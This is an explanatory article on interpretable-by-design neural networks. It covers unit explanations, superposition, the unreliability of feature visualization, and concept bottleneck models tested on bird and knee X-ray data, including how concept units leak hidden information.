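# Neural networks built so that every unit can be explained, and where the explanations fail

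## Why one readable unit does not vouch for the others

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an answer through a long series of small calculations. A training procedure, not a programmer, sets the numbers that govern those calculations (the weights), adjusting them over many examples until the answers are good enough. The resulting network usually works well but is hard to understand. Mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies the internal workings of these networks, mostly tries to work out what the parts of a finished network do. Another line of work builds the network from the start so that each part has a meaning a person can understand: a named concept, a likeness to a training picture, or a single feature of the input. Much of the motivation for this approach comes from what researchers found when they examined ordinary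 networks one part at a time.

### What a unit is and how people explain one

A unit is one number inside a network that a person can inspect on its own. A typical unit multiplies each number from the layer before it by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through an activation function. The result is the unit's activation for that input, and a unit "responds to" whatever makes its activation high. ReLU, a very common activation function, turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. In image networks, researchers usually count a whole channel as one unit. A channel is a small filter that the network applies at every position in the picture. By that count, GoogLeNet, an older image classifier also called Inception-V1, has roughly seven thousand units.

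A unit explanation is a statement, image or set of examples meant to show what a unit responds to. The simplest kind is the set of examples that activate the unit most strongly. To find them, a researcher runs a large collection of images or sentences through the network, sorts them by the unit's activation and looks at the top nine or ten.

Feature visualization synthesises an image, so it needs no collection of existing ones. A program starts from random noise and changes the pixels step by step to raise the unit's activation. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) writes the step as x ← x + η ∂f(x)/∂x, where x is the image, f(x) is the unit's activation and η sets the size of the step. The process ends at a local maximum, which may not be the highest activation possible. Practitioners also shift and rotate the image at random during this process, because the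 results otherwise tend to be patterns that look like noise.

A label is a short phrase such as "dog snouts". People can write labels by hand, but in 2023 Bills and colleagues had the language model GPT-4 write them, according to *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024). They showed GPT-4 the inputs that activated a neuron most strongly and asked what those inputs had in common. They then scored the label by how well it predicted the neuron's activation on new inputs.

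In their usual forms, all three kinds of explanation start from the unit's highest activations, which can be unrepresentative. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, retell Ferenc Huszár's example of a unit that responds to images of random static. The synthesised "optimal" image for that unit may be a plain grey square, which looks nothing like the images the unit responds to in practice.

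### Units with several meanings

The examples that activate a unit most strongly can mislead even when they look consistent. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied neurons, as such units are usually called, in the last layer of the language model BERT. When they fed it questions from the website Quora, the sentences that most activated neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs. With passages from Wikipedia, the top sentences began with a date and described an event. With sentences from novels, the top sentences described characters taking a document, business card or walkie-talkie out of a bag, pocket or coat.

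Both annotators found a pattern in the top-ten lists of 20 out of 25 randomly chosen neurons. Each neuron showed 2.5 distinct patterns on average across four datasets, although each list on its own would have supported a confident label. Lists for random directions (arbitrary mixtures of all the neurons) contained patterns in 27 of 33 cases, compared with 4 of 29 for sentences drawn at random. A clear pattern among a neuron's strongest examples is therefore weak evidence that the neuron itself represents anything.

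A unit is monosemantic if it responds to one feature and polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated ones. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that fires for city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names. A leading explanation is superposition, in which the network stores more features than it has units by spreading each feature over several units.

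For example, suppose a layer has two units and the network needs three features: dog snouts, car wheels and printed lettering. The two activations are the coordinates of a point on a plane, and each feature can have its own direction on that plane, 120 degrees from the other two. The directions are (0.87, 0.50) for snouts, (−0.87, 0.50) for wheels and (0, −1) for lettering. To read a feature back, the next layer multiplies the two activations by that feature's direction, adds the products and sets any negative result to zero.

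| In the picture | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Snout reading | Wheel reading | Lettering reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snout | 0.87 | 0.50 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Wheel | −0.87 | 0.50 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Lettering | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Snout and wheel | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only one of the three features is present, the next layer recovers it perfectly from two numbers. When two are present, each comes back at half strength, and when all three are present, they cancel out. The arrangement is therefore useful when features are rare, but it makes the units hard to interpret. Unit 2 responds equally to snouts and wheels, so no single label would be right for it.

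Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that small networks learn such arrangements in training. They gave a network five features of unequal importance and only two dimensions to store them in. When the features were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80 percent of the time, it stored four of them in opposite pairs, and at 90 percent it stored all five as a pentagon. They also found triangles like the one above. Larger layers have room for far more features, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with the number of units. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

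Superposition may not be the only cause of polysemantic neurons. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) cites work by Lecomte and colleagues in which random starting weights produced them even though the network had spare capacity. If that is common, adding units alone will not solve the problem. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) gives each unit several descriptions instead of a single label and scores how diverse they are. This makes the explanations more accurate but leaves the units as polysemantic as before.

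### When the picture and the behaviour come apart

Feature visualization once seemed to avoid the quirks of any particular dataset, because it generates an input that strongly activates a unit rather than selecting one from existing images. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) tested how reliable these visualizations are by asking whether someone with access to a network could change them without changing how the network behaves on real photographs.

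Researchers changed the visualization of an output unit in Inception-V1 by adding a handful of units, including one that had learned to tell photographs from the synthetic images that arise during visualization. The altered output unit behaved as the original had on photographs, but during visualization it took its signal from somewhere else, so a unit for feathers could yield a picture of a donut. Treating the whole last layer this way lowered the network's accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, only from 69.1 to 68.7 percent. A different construction, in a network called ResNet-50, gave all 512 units of one layer nearly the same visualization without changing accuracy.

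Few people have a motive to sabotage a network like this, and Geirhos and colleagues present it as a proof of concept. Their check on an unmodified Inception-V1 matters more for ordinary use. If a synthesised "cat" image explains how the network handles cats, it should activate roughly the same intermediate units as photographs of cats do. In the first two thirds of the layers, the activations for cat photographs resembled those for the cat visualization about as little as they resembled those for photographs of unrelated things. The similarity rose only in the last third. Geirhos and colleagues tested one network and one visualization method, but researchers had developed the method on that network.

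Geirhos and colleagues then examined theoretically when a visualization is guaranteed to help someone predict a unit's activation for a new input. They assumed the person knows exactly which inputs drive the unit highest and lowest, and both activations. Guessing the midpoint between those activations is never wrong by more than half the unit's range. They proved that if the person knows only that the unit belongs to a neural network, no way of reading the visualization guarantees a better prediction. This is because for any unit there is another with the same peak and trough that behaves quite differently in between, and both units have the same visualization.

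The guarantee still fails if we know that the unit's function is convex or that it always rises with its inputs. It also fails if we try to predict only whether the new activation will be nearer the maximum or the minimum, unless we know that the unit changes very slowly with its input. Full guarantees were possible only for constant functions and for straight-line functions of a single input, and an image has thousands of inputs.

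These results show that confidence in a visualization has to come from independent knowledge of the unit's structure. They are worst-case results, so they do not show that any particular visualization is wrong. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that people should use visualizations to explore, not to confirm, and suggested building networks that enforce suitable structure from the start.

Later work has mostly tried to improve explanations after training. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* describes a unit over its entire activation range, in the stated hope that such descriptions are harder to fool. *VITAL* (2025) keeps feature visualization and tries to make the images easier to understand by aligning them with the distribution of real images. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) returns to guarantees, this time for labels.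 It treats labelling a neuron as the reverse of learning, and bounds how much worse a label may fit new data than the data used to choose it. This improves on having no bound, but the bound is general and ignores how concepts relate to each other.

The older problem with feature visualization remains. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) applied the technique to a model of human brain responses and produced face-like images for a region known to respond to faces. But the image with the highest activation was not the most face-like, and the paper warns that optimised images exceed anything in natural data.

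### What a sample of units can tell

Even if some units have good explanations, the units nobody has examined may not. Some of the best data on this come from Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*. For 767 units in nine image networks, they showed people the images that activated a unit most and least, then asked which of two new photographs would activate it more. With real images as the explanation, people chose correctly about 80 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Synthesised images helped less in every network.

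Those fairly encouraging scores came from a test in which the two photographs were taken from the extreme ends of the unit's range. When the researchers made the choice slightly harder in two of the networks, by taking photographs from the 99th percentile of activation, scores dropped sharply, and with synthesised images they fell close to chance. A unit's high score on the easy version did not reliably predict a high score on the harder one. Zimmermann and colleagues also found that scores differed considerably between units of the same network. Neither how sparsely a unit activated nor how tightly its activation was concentrated in the picture predicted these differences, and depth in the network mattered in only a couple of cases.

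So a readable unit gives little ground for trusting its neighbours. A random sample can estimate the average, but it doesn't identify which of the unchecked units are exceptions, and there may be many. The study was designed to test 84 units per network. If 84 units drawn at random from GoogLeNet's seven thousand all proved readable, the usual 95 percent confidence bound would still allow up to about 3.5 percent, or some 250 units, to be unreadable. The researchers estimate that testing every unit in that one small network with human raters would cost around 25,000 dollars. An automatic score is cheaper, and *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) reports one that correlates well with human measurements. It could identify the unreadable units but would not make them readable.

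Better networks are also not automatically easier to read. None of the nine networks was easier to read than GoogLeNet, the oldest design. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) tested newer networks with 377 people and found that four large general-purpose vision models were less interpretable than conventionally trained models of the same size. The study tested features that a second network had extracted from the activations, so its results apply only indirectly to raw units.

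The readable units may also not be the ones that matter. Leavitt and Morcos review experiments in which researchers switched off single units and measured the effect on the network's performance. In image classifiers, units that responded selectively to one class were no more important than units with no clear preference. Removing a "sentiment neuron" from a language model barely affected its ability to detect sentiment. However, one study of language networks found that removing selective units did more damage. Switching off a unit can understate its importance, because other units may hold the same information.

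### Building the meaning in

If nobody can check every unit afterwards, one option is to design the network so that every unit has a meaning from the start. This approach is popular enough to have its own section, "interpretability-by-design", in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability. Researchers have taken three main routes. Concept bottleneck models train each unit in one layer to predict a concept that people have named, such as the colour of a bird's wing. Prototype networks such as ProtoPNet tie each unit to a piece of a training image, so that its activation measures resemblance to that piece. Other designs, such as those using the activation function SoLU, make units within a layer compete, which pushes each one to specialise in a single feature.

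A constraint during training is still only an attempt, and a unit with an official name can misbehave like any other. Three questions can be put to every such design:

1. Does the unit respond to what its explanation names, on ordinary inputs as well as on the strongest examples?
2. Does the unit carry nothing else?
3. Does the network's answer depend only on units that have explanations?

Answering the second question requires a measure of how much information a number carries. The mutual information between two quantities, written I(A; B), is the average number of bits you learn about one by knowing the other. It is zero when the two are independent, and one bit when A is a fair coin toss and B is an exact record of the result. For a unit named after a wing colour, we want to know how many bits we can still learn about the rest of the picture from its activation once we know the wing colour.

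## A network that must name bird and knee features before it answers

Concept bottleneck models assign a named concept to every unit in one layer before training starts. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues tested the design on photographs of birds and X-rays of knees in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020). *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) still treats most networks of this kind as variants of their version.

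Koh and colleagues imagine a radiologist who uses a network to grade arthritis. She might want to know whether the network detected a bone spur, and whether it would still predict severe arthritis without one. An ordinary network has no unit for bone spurs that she could read or change to find out. Researchers had built models with named concepts for faces and animals in 2009, but neural networks trained from image to answer soon overtook them in accuracy. Koh and colleagues wanted to know whether using named concepts had to make a model less accurate.

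### Two functions and two losses

The concept encoder, g, takes an image x and produces k numbers, one for each of k named concepts. The label predictor, f, turns those numbers into the answer, ŷ, so the whole network computes ŷ = f(g(x)). The layer of k numbers is called the concept bottleneck because f receives nothing else about the image. Koh and colleagues built such networks from ordinary image networks by resizing one layer to k units and adding a term to the training loss that ties each unit to its concept.

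Training reduces two losses, which are numbers that measure how far an output is from the right one. The concept loss compares each unit's output with the label a person gave for its concept, and the task loss compares the final answer with the correct one. Every training image therefore needs a full set of concept labels as well as a correct answer, though the finished network needs only the image.

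Koh and colleagues compared three ways of combining the losses. Independent training teaches g to predict the concepts from images and, separately, teaches f to predict the answer from the human concept labels. The two parts meet only afterwards, when f has to work with g's imperfect scores. Sequential training teaches g in the same way but then trains f on g's scores, so f can adapt to the mistakes g tends to make. Joint training adjusts both parts at once to minimise, over all training images,

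L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ Σ_j L_C(g_j(x), c_j)

where L_Y is the task loss, L_C is the concept loss, c_j is the label for concept j and λ sets how much the concepts count. As λ shrinks towards zero the result becomes an ordinary network, and as λ grows it approaches the sequential one. Only in joint training does the task loss reach the concept units, so only there can the network bend its concepts to get more answers right.

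For yes-or-no concepts, each unit computes a logit, which can be any real number. The sigmoid function, σ(ℓ) = 1/(1 + e^−ℓ), turns the logit into a probability, so a logit of 0 becomes 0.5 and a logit of 4 becomes 0.98. In the sequential and joint bird networks, f takes the logits, not the probabilities, as input.

### Bird labels by species, knee labels by X-ray

The bird photographs come from CUB, a dataset of 11,788 photographs of 200 species that Wah, Branson and colleagues collected and described in *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset* (2011). They took its 312 yes-or-no attributes from an online tool for identifying birds. The attributes fall into 28 groups, such as belly colour, with one attribute for each possible answer. Workers on Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, labelled every photograph. According to *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022), people can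 often name a wing colour or judge a beak's length without knowing the species, which makes such concepts attractive as a layer for humans to correct.

The attribute labels are noisy. Wah and colleagues warned that they are more open to error and opinion than species names. Each label came from a single worker who was not a bird expert, and one worker might see a reddish-brown belly where another saw a red one. To reduce this noise, Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crow photographs were labeled "black wings", every crow photograph got that label. They then dropped any attribute that fewer than ten species had, which left 112.

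The vote removes noise, but it also makes each label describe the species rather than the bird in the picture, which may be a female, a juvenile or half hidden behind a branch. Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*, give the example of the black tern. Most of its photographs show black underparts and some show white, but after the vote all of them are labelled black. They found that the network tended to score the white birds as black underneath, which helped it identify the species correctly. A score that matched the photograph could lead it to the wrong species.

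Voting also gives each species a fixed list of 112 answers. A concept encoder could in principle get every concept right by recognising the species and reproducing its list, without using the wings. High concept accuracy on these labels is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that a "black wings" unit detects black wings.

The knee X-rays don't have this problem, because each one has its own concept labels. They come from the Osteoarthritis Initiative (OAI), a study of people who have knee osteoarthritis or are at high risk of it. Koh and colleagues used 36,369 observations of single knees from 4,172 patients. The network predicts the Kellgren-Lawrence grade, a standard measure of the disease's severity. Radiologists use much the same concepts when they assign this grade.

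These labels also have gaps. Radiologists had recorded most of the clinical features only for participants who ever reached grade 2 in at least one knee. Koh and colleagues filled in zeros for everyone else, assuming the features were absent. The concepts then could not separate most grade 0 knees from grade 1 knees, so the researchers merged the two grades, which left a scale from 0 to 3. They also dropped eight features that were missing from at least 95 percent of the training data. The remaining ten record bone spurs, hardened bone and narrowing of the joint space in different parts of the knee.

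### What the bottleneck costs in accuracy

Koh and colleagues reported the errors below for images the networks had not seen in training. RMSE, or root mean square error, is a typical error size that gives extra weight to large errors. For the knee concepts, errors are measured in standard deviations of each concept.

| Network | Knee grade (RMSE) | Wrong species | Knee concepts (RMSE) | Wrong bird concepts |
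|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% | 0.529 | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% | 0.527 | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% | 0.543 | 3.1% |
| Ordinary | 0.441 | 17.5% | 0.680 | 9.3% |

The ordinary network has no concept units, so its concept errors are those of linear probes. Each probe is a small extra model that predicts a concept from a weighted sum of the trained network's activations. The probes had clearly higher errors than the bottlenecks. This supports training a network to predict the concepts, at least when we know beforehand which ones we want.

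Koh and colleagues describe the bottlenecks' task accuracy as comparable to the ordinary network's. That is fair for the knees, where the bottlenecks did slightly better, but generous for the birds. The independent and sequential networks misidentified over a third more birds than the ordinary one, and joint training recovered only part of the difference. (The dataset's page at Caltech warns that test photographs may overlap with ImageNet, which Koh and colleagues used to pretrain the bird networks. This could flatter all four rows.)

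Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, attribute the accuracy cost of strict bottlenecks to useful information that the chosen concepts leave out. This can't be the main reason on CUB. When Shin and colleagues replaced every concept score with its species-level label, the task error fell to zero, so the 112 concepts are enough to tell the species apart. The network loses accuracy because it predicts some of the concepts wrongly. An error rate of 3.4 percent means nearly four wrong concepts per photograph, and in Shin and colleagues' experiments a single wrong concept raised the task error by 25 percent.

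The knee concepts also helped the network learn from less data. With about a quarter of the training set, the sequential network did as well as the ordinary one did with all of it. Koh and colleagues analysed a simplified linear case to see when to expect such gains. Suppose an input consists of d numbers, the k concepts are linear functions of it with noise of variance σ_C², and the answer is a linear function of the concepts with noise of variance σ_Y². Call the part of the error that better training could remove the excess error. With a very large training set, the independent bottleneck's excess error divided by the ordinary model's is at most

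((k/d) σ_Y² + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²)

If there is one concept for every hundred inputs and the concepts are a tenth as noisy as the answer, this comes to 0.1. If the concepts are as noisy as the answer, it rises to about 0.5. So the bottleneck helps most when there are few concepts and people can label them reliably.

The bottleneck makes the species prediction depend on the concepts. Koh and colleagues also trained an ordinary network, without a bottleneck, to predict the concepts as a side task. It had the lowest species error of all, 16.2 percent, but it doesn't use its concept predictions to choose the species, so a user can change "black wings" from no to yes and the answer will stay the same.

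### One photograph, one correction

In the bird networks, f is a single layer of weights, so anyone can follow the arithmetic from concepts to answer. The example below uses a photograph of a scarlet tanager, a red bird with black wings, in which glare makes the wings hard to see. It has four concepts and three species instead of the networks' 112 and 200, and it feeds probabilities to f. All the example's numbers are illustrative and do not come from Koh and colleagues.

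| Concept unit | Score | Corrected score | Weight: scarlet tanager | Weight: summer tanager | Weight: cardinal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red belly | 0.95 | 0.95 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Black wings | 0.30 | 1 | 3 | −2 | −1 |
| Red wings | 0.70 | 0 | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| Crested head | 0.10 | 0.10 | −2 | −2 | 4 |
| **Total before** | | | 1.20 | 2.50 | 1.75 |
| **Total after** | | | 4.70 | −0.30 | 0.35 |

The concept encoder produces the four scores in the second column. For each species, f multiplies each score by the species' weight for that concept and adds the results. The summer tanager, which is red all over, gets 0.95 × 2 + 0.30 × (−2) + 0.70 × 2 + 0.10 × (−2) = 2.50. To turn the three totals into probabilities, the network raises e to the power of each total and divides each result by the sum of all three results. The summer tanager gets 57 percent, the cardinal 27 and the scarlet tanager 16,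 so the network gives the wrong answer.

A birdwatcher sees that the wing scores are wrong. She sets "black wings" to 1 and "red wings" to 0, and f repeats its sum. The scarlet tanager now has 98 percent. Replacing a concept score is called an intervention. It also gives us an explanation we can check. The network answered "summer tanager" because of its wing scores, and with the right ones it would have answered "scarlet tanager".

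An intervention changes only a number in the network, not the bird or knee itself. A concept also need not cause the outcome it helps predict. Koh and colleagues note that swelling could help predict arthritis, and that correcting a swelling score could improve the prediction, even if swelling does not cause arthritis.

### How far corrections help

Koh and colleagues simulated expert radiologists and birdwatchers with a program that looked up the true concept value in the dataset and put it into the network.

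On the knee X-rays, correcting two of the ten concepts cut the RMSE from above 0.4 to about 0.3. The program always started with the concepts whose correction had helped most on a separate set of X-rays. When it corrected all ten, the independent network did best, as one would expect, because its label predictor had learned from true concept values.

On the birds, accuracy improved greatly only after several corrections. The program chose attribute groups at random, so it often corrected something irrelevant to the bird in question. Each correction covered a whole group, since a person who can see the wings can name their colour without being asked about every possible colour separately. In Shin and colleagues' experiments, random corrections had to cover 11 of the 28 groups to halve the error, but 7 were enough when the groups with the most uncertain scores were corrected first. The difference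 was larger when concepts were corrected individually, with 43 corrections needed at random and 12 when starting with the most uncertain.

Corrections did not help every network. The joint bird network did not improve, though it was the most accurate of the three bottlenecks. Its label predictor reads logits, and a logit has no true value to copy in, so Koh and colleagues substituted a high or low value from the training data. They suspected that this substitution was partly to blame. When they retrained the network so that the label predictor read probabilities, corrections worked better, but the error before any correction rose from 19.9 to 22.4 percent. On the knees, a joint network with λ at 0.01 got slightly worse when the program gave it the true concepts, because its concept scores had drifted too far from the concepts they were named after. Espinosa Zarlenga treats the response to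 corrections as a working test of whether a network uses its concepts as an expert would, and both of these networks did poorly on it.

The bird results probably overstate how well corrections would work in real use. The simulated expert never makes a mistake, and it supplies the species-level label, which a person looking at a white-bellied black tern would not. The results may also understate the benefit, because the procedure in Koh and colleagues' appendix set a part's concepts to zero when that part was out of sight. A bird with hidden wings was therefore recorded as not having black ones. Shin and colleagues tried this on photographs whose concepts the network had already got right, where corrections should change nothing, and the error rose to more than seven times its starting value.

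Shin and colleagues also tested a set of skin photographs labeled with medical concepts. Correcting every concept still left an error of about 29 percent, so the zero error they reached on CUB depends on a very complete set of concepts. Species-level voting also helps reach zero error, because it removes all variation within a species.

### What the losses ask of a unit

The design's one guarantee is that f can use the image only through the k concept scores. Adding a side channel, a direct route from the image to the answer, would break this guarantee. Koh and colleagues considered one as a remedy for missing concepts, but pointed out that it might carry information about a concept that a person had just corrected.

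The guarantee of named units covers only the concept layer. The concept encoder is an ordinary image network whose internal units have no names. In the knee network, f also has two layers of 50 unnamed units between the concepts and the grade. An expert can see which concept scores went into f and what grade came out, but she can't read the steps between them as she could read the weights in the bird network.

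The concept loss pushes each unit to match its label, on average, over images like those in the training set. It does not require the unit's output to depend on the body part the unit is named after. Koh and colleagues acknowledge that a network can reach high concept accuracy through accidental patterns in the data. In one experiment, they pasted the birds onto new backgrounds, giving each species one kind of scenery in training and another in testing. The bottleneck networks misidentified 48 to 50 percent of the birds, compared with 63 percent for the ordinary network. Several species share each concept, so no concept was tied to a single background. Even so, the concept error was about 7 percent, twice as high as on the original photographs, which suggests that the units had learned something from the scenery.

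The losses also don't penalize a unit for carrying information beyond its concept. The concept loss increases I(Ĉ; C), the mutual information between the unit's value Ĉ and the concept C, but no term limits I(Ĉ; X | C), the information the unit still gives about the image X once we know the concept. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) makes the same point with a diagram in which the standard design predicts each concept from its unit, but not the unit from its concept.

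Joint training can even reward the extra information. Suppose the "red belly" unit in a joint bird network gives summer tanagers a logit of 4 and scarlet tanagers a logit of 8 (again, illustrative numbers). These correspond to probabilities of 0.982 and 0.9997, so both predictions are confident and correct. The concept loss, −ln of the probability, is 0.018 for the first and 0.0003 for the second. Koh and colleagues set λ to 0.01 for the birds, so the lower logit adds less than 0.0002 to the total loss, if we ignore the extra weight they gave to rare labels. The label predictor f receives the logits and can use the gap to tell the two species apart, though both have red bellies. In independent training, f sees only true labels and can't learn to use the gap, but the unit can still carry the information. Within about a year of the paper, researchers reported such extra information in trained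 concept units and called it leakage.

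## How concept units came to carry hidden information

In 2021 two groups of researchers found that some trained concept units seemed to use the wrong part of the picture, and that some carried far more information about the answer than their concepts could provide.

### Where the wing unit looks

In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) trained bottleneck networks on the same bird and knee images as Koh and colleagues, then drew saliency maps for single concept units. A saliency map shows how much each pixel contributes to a unit's output. The simplest version uses the gradient, which is how fast the output changes as the pixel changes. Integrated Gradients, the paper's main method, adds up gradients along a path from a neutral image to the actual image.

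The saliency map for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and for "leg color", three different saliency methods all missed the leg, even though the networks had predicted the concepts correctly for these photographs. Independently trained networks did no better than jointly trained ones, so the task loss can't be the only cause. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) drew the maps another way and found that the bird's eye contributed to many unrelated concepts, although a map that highlights the eye would look quite convincing if seen only for an eye-colour unit.

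The species-level labels probably explain much of this, since a unit can match them just by detecting the species. The saliency maps are also weak evidence by themselves, and Margeloiu and colleagues suspect that existing methods for producing them may be ill-suited to concept bottlenecks.

Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024) ran a more direct test in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* by changing the picture and checking whether the score changed. They define a concept's local region as the smallest set of pixels that determines whether the concept is present. A unit respects locality if its score depends only on that region. In one test, they blacked out the concept's own region and measured how much the score changed, on a scale from 0 to 1. Then they blacked out the regions of other concepts.

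| Images | Concepts | Score change, own region hidden | Score change, other regions hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial shapes | Square or triangle at each position | 0.500 | 0.052 |
| COCO (everyday scenes) | Objects such as bowls and spoons | 0.144 | 0.095 |
| CUB (birds) | Colours and shapes of body parts | 0.113 | 0.107 |

Hiding the relevant part of a bird changed the network's prediction hardly more than hiding an irrelevant part. In one photograph, Raman and colleagues blacked out the tail, and the prediction for tail colour stayed the same. They attributed this to the network inferring the tail from the head and body. The bird dataset marks only the centre of each part, so they hid a circle around that point, which may have left some of a large part, such as a wing, visible. But they got similar results with circles of other sizes.

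The units trained on artificial shapes did depend mainly on their own regions. In those pictures, the shape at one position can't be predicted from the shape at another, so other regions don't help a unit identify its concept. That suggests the bird units use other regions because the rest of the bird is so informative. Raman and colleagues also found that training on more varied combinations of concepts made the scores steadier. When the training data contained half of the available combinations, two images with the same value for a concept differed in score by at most 0.06 on average for the shapes, and by 0.14 for the birds and everyday scenes.

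Their harshest test was less reassuring for the shapes. It let a program change everything outside a concept's region in any way that would move the score. The average shift was at least 0.4 in every network and above 0.9 in those with seven layers, although all of them had perfect concept accuracy. Deeper networks did worse even when the researchers held the number of weights constant. But the program could produce pictures unlike anything in the data, and the same kind of seven-layer network barely reacted to ordinary black patches. The result is therefore stronger evidence about deliberate tampering than about how the units work on normal images.

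Locality and leakage are separate problems. A "tail colour" unit that uses input from the head may still output only the tail colour, while a unit that uses input only from the tail can output a score that also contains other information.

### One concept that predicts almost as well as ten

To look for leakage, Margeloiu and colleagues built ten knee networks, each with a single unit for a different concept. They compared each network with what they call a concept oracle, a model that predicts the arthritis grade from the concept's true value. If the unit carried only its concept, the network should predict the grade about as well as the oracle.

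The jointly trained networks did much better, with errors from 0.44 to 0.50 whichever concept they used, compared with 0.59 to 0.80 for the oracle. The gap was largest for the tenth concept, where the oracle's error was 0.80 and the joint network's was 0.44. A joint network with all ten concepts had an error of 0.42, only slightly lower than the network that used the tenth concept alone.

Sequential and independent training gave errors close to the oracle's, and Margeloiu and colleagues concluded that joint training was to blame. They suggested that independent training might be the only way to get a bottleneck that works as intended. But joint training may not be the only cause. For nine of the ten concepts in their table, the sequential network had a slightly lower error than the oracle, which shouldn't happen if its unit held only the concept.

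### Predicting odd and even from digits that never appear

In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021), Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues soon showed that leakage can occur without joint training. They had a network tell odd digits from even ones in MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits. Its two concepts were "is a four" and "is a five". They removed every four and five from the training and test images, and kept equal numbers of odd and even digits.

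The correct value of both concepts was now "no" for every image. A label predictor given those values could only guess, and would be right half the time. But when the researchers trained a network sequentially, so that its concept encoder never learned which digits were odd, its label predictor was right 69 percent of the time.

The encoder had never seen a four or a five, so its scores for those digits can't have been good measures of them. But both scores correlated with the first principal component of the images (−0.72 and −0.67), which is the weighted sum of pixels that varies most across the collection. That sum alone is enough to distinguish odd digits from even ones 86 percent of the time. A soft concept score, which the network passes on as a continuous number, depends on how far the image lies from the boundary between yes and no, and that distance carries information about the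 image.

This is an extreme case, since real concepts usually have examples. Mahinpei and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with concepts that had examples but no meaning. They drew random flat boundaries through the space of possible images and labelled each image by which side of each boundary it fell on. The images showed only the digits 0, 1, 6 and 7, in equal numbers, and the task was again to classify each digit as odd or even.

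| Random concepts | Accuracy from true yes-or-no values | Accuracy from soft scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 2 | 65.3% | 71.6% |
| 5 | 72.2% | 80.6% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 50 | 78.2% | 89.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

The soft scores always did better, and their advantage grew from 3 to 14 percentage points as the number of concepts rose. With a hundred concepts, the network came fairly close to the 99 percent that a similar network reached directly from the pixels.

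In the yes-or-no column, a hundred answers to meaningless questions correctly predicted odd or even 78 percent of the time. It would be wrong to call this leakage, because each answer is exactly the value of its concept.

 It does mean that good task accuracy is poor evidence that a network's concepts are relevant to the task.

Leakage gets worse when the list of concepts is incomplete. Mahinpei and colleagues made artificial data from three independent numbers. Each concept recorded whether one of the numbers was positive, and the task was to predict whether at least two of the three were. Someone who knows only the first two concepts can answer with certainty when they agree but has to guess when they differ, so the best possible accuracy is 75 percent. A jointly trained bottleneck with units for just those two concepts got more than 90 percent.

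The researchers then measured what information the two units held using the AUC, the chance that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). Each unit predicted its own concept with an AUC of at least 0.97, but it also predicted the missing third concept with an AUC of about 0.75. Adding a spare unit for the missing concept didn't prevent this leakage, because the spare unit did not reliably learn that concept. Even with all three concepts named, each unit predicted the other two with AUCs of around 0.65. In a separate test, a method that removes correlations between units also failed to stop the leakage, since two quantities can be uncorrelated and still depend on each other.

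### How two correct scores can give away the answer

Concept scores can always be correct and still carry hidden information. Suppose a network has two concept units, "left knee" and "right knee", and has to predict Y, which is 1 if the knee has arthritis and 0 if it is healthy. Exactly one of the concepts is true of any X-ray. In this example arthritis is equally common on both sides, so knowing which knee it is doesn't help predict Y. The four kinds of X-ray below are equally common, and the numbers are illustrative.

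| X-ray | Y | "Left knee" score | "Right knee" score | Sum | Rounded scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left, healthy | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.0 | (1, 0) |
| Right, healthy | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.0 | (0, 1) |
| Left, arthritis | 1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.1 | (1, 0) |
| Right, arthritis | 1 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.1 | (0, 1) |

If we count any score above 0.5 as a yes, both units are right on every X-ray. But the scores add up to 1.0 for a healthy knee and 1.1 for one with arthritis. A linear label predictor can therefore classify every X-ray correctly by adding the scores and checking whether the total is above 1.05.

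Hard concepts pass on only the rounded values, so the total is always 1 and no label predictor can do better than chance. This is the correct result for concepts that have nothing to do with arthritis.

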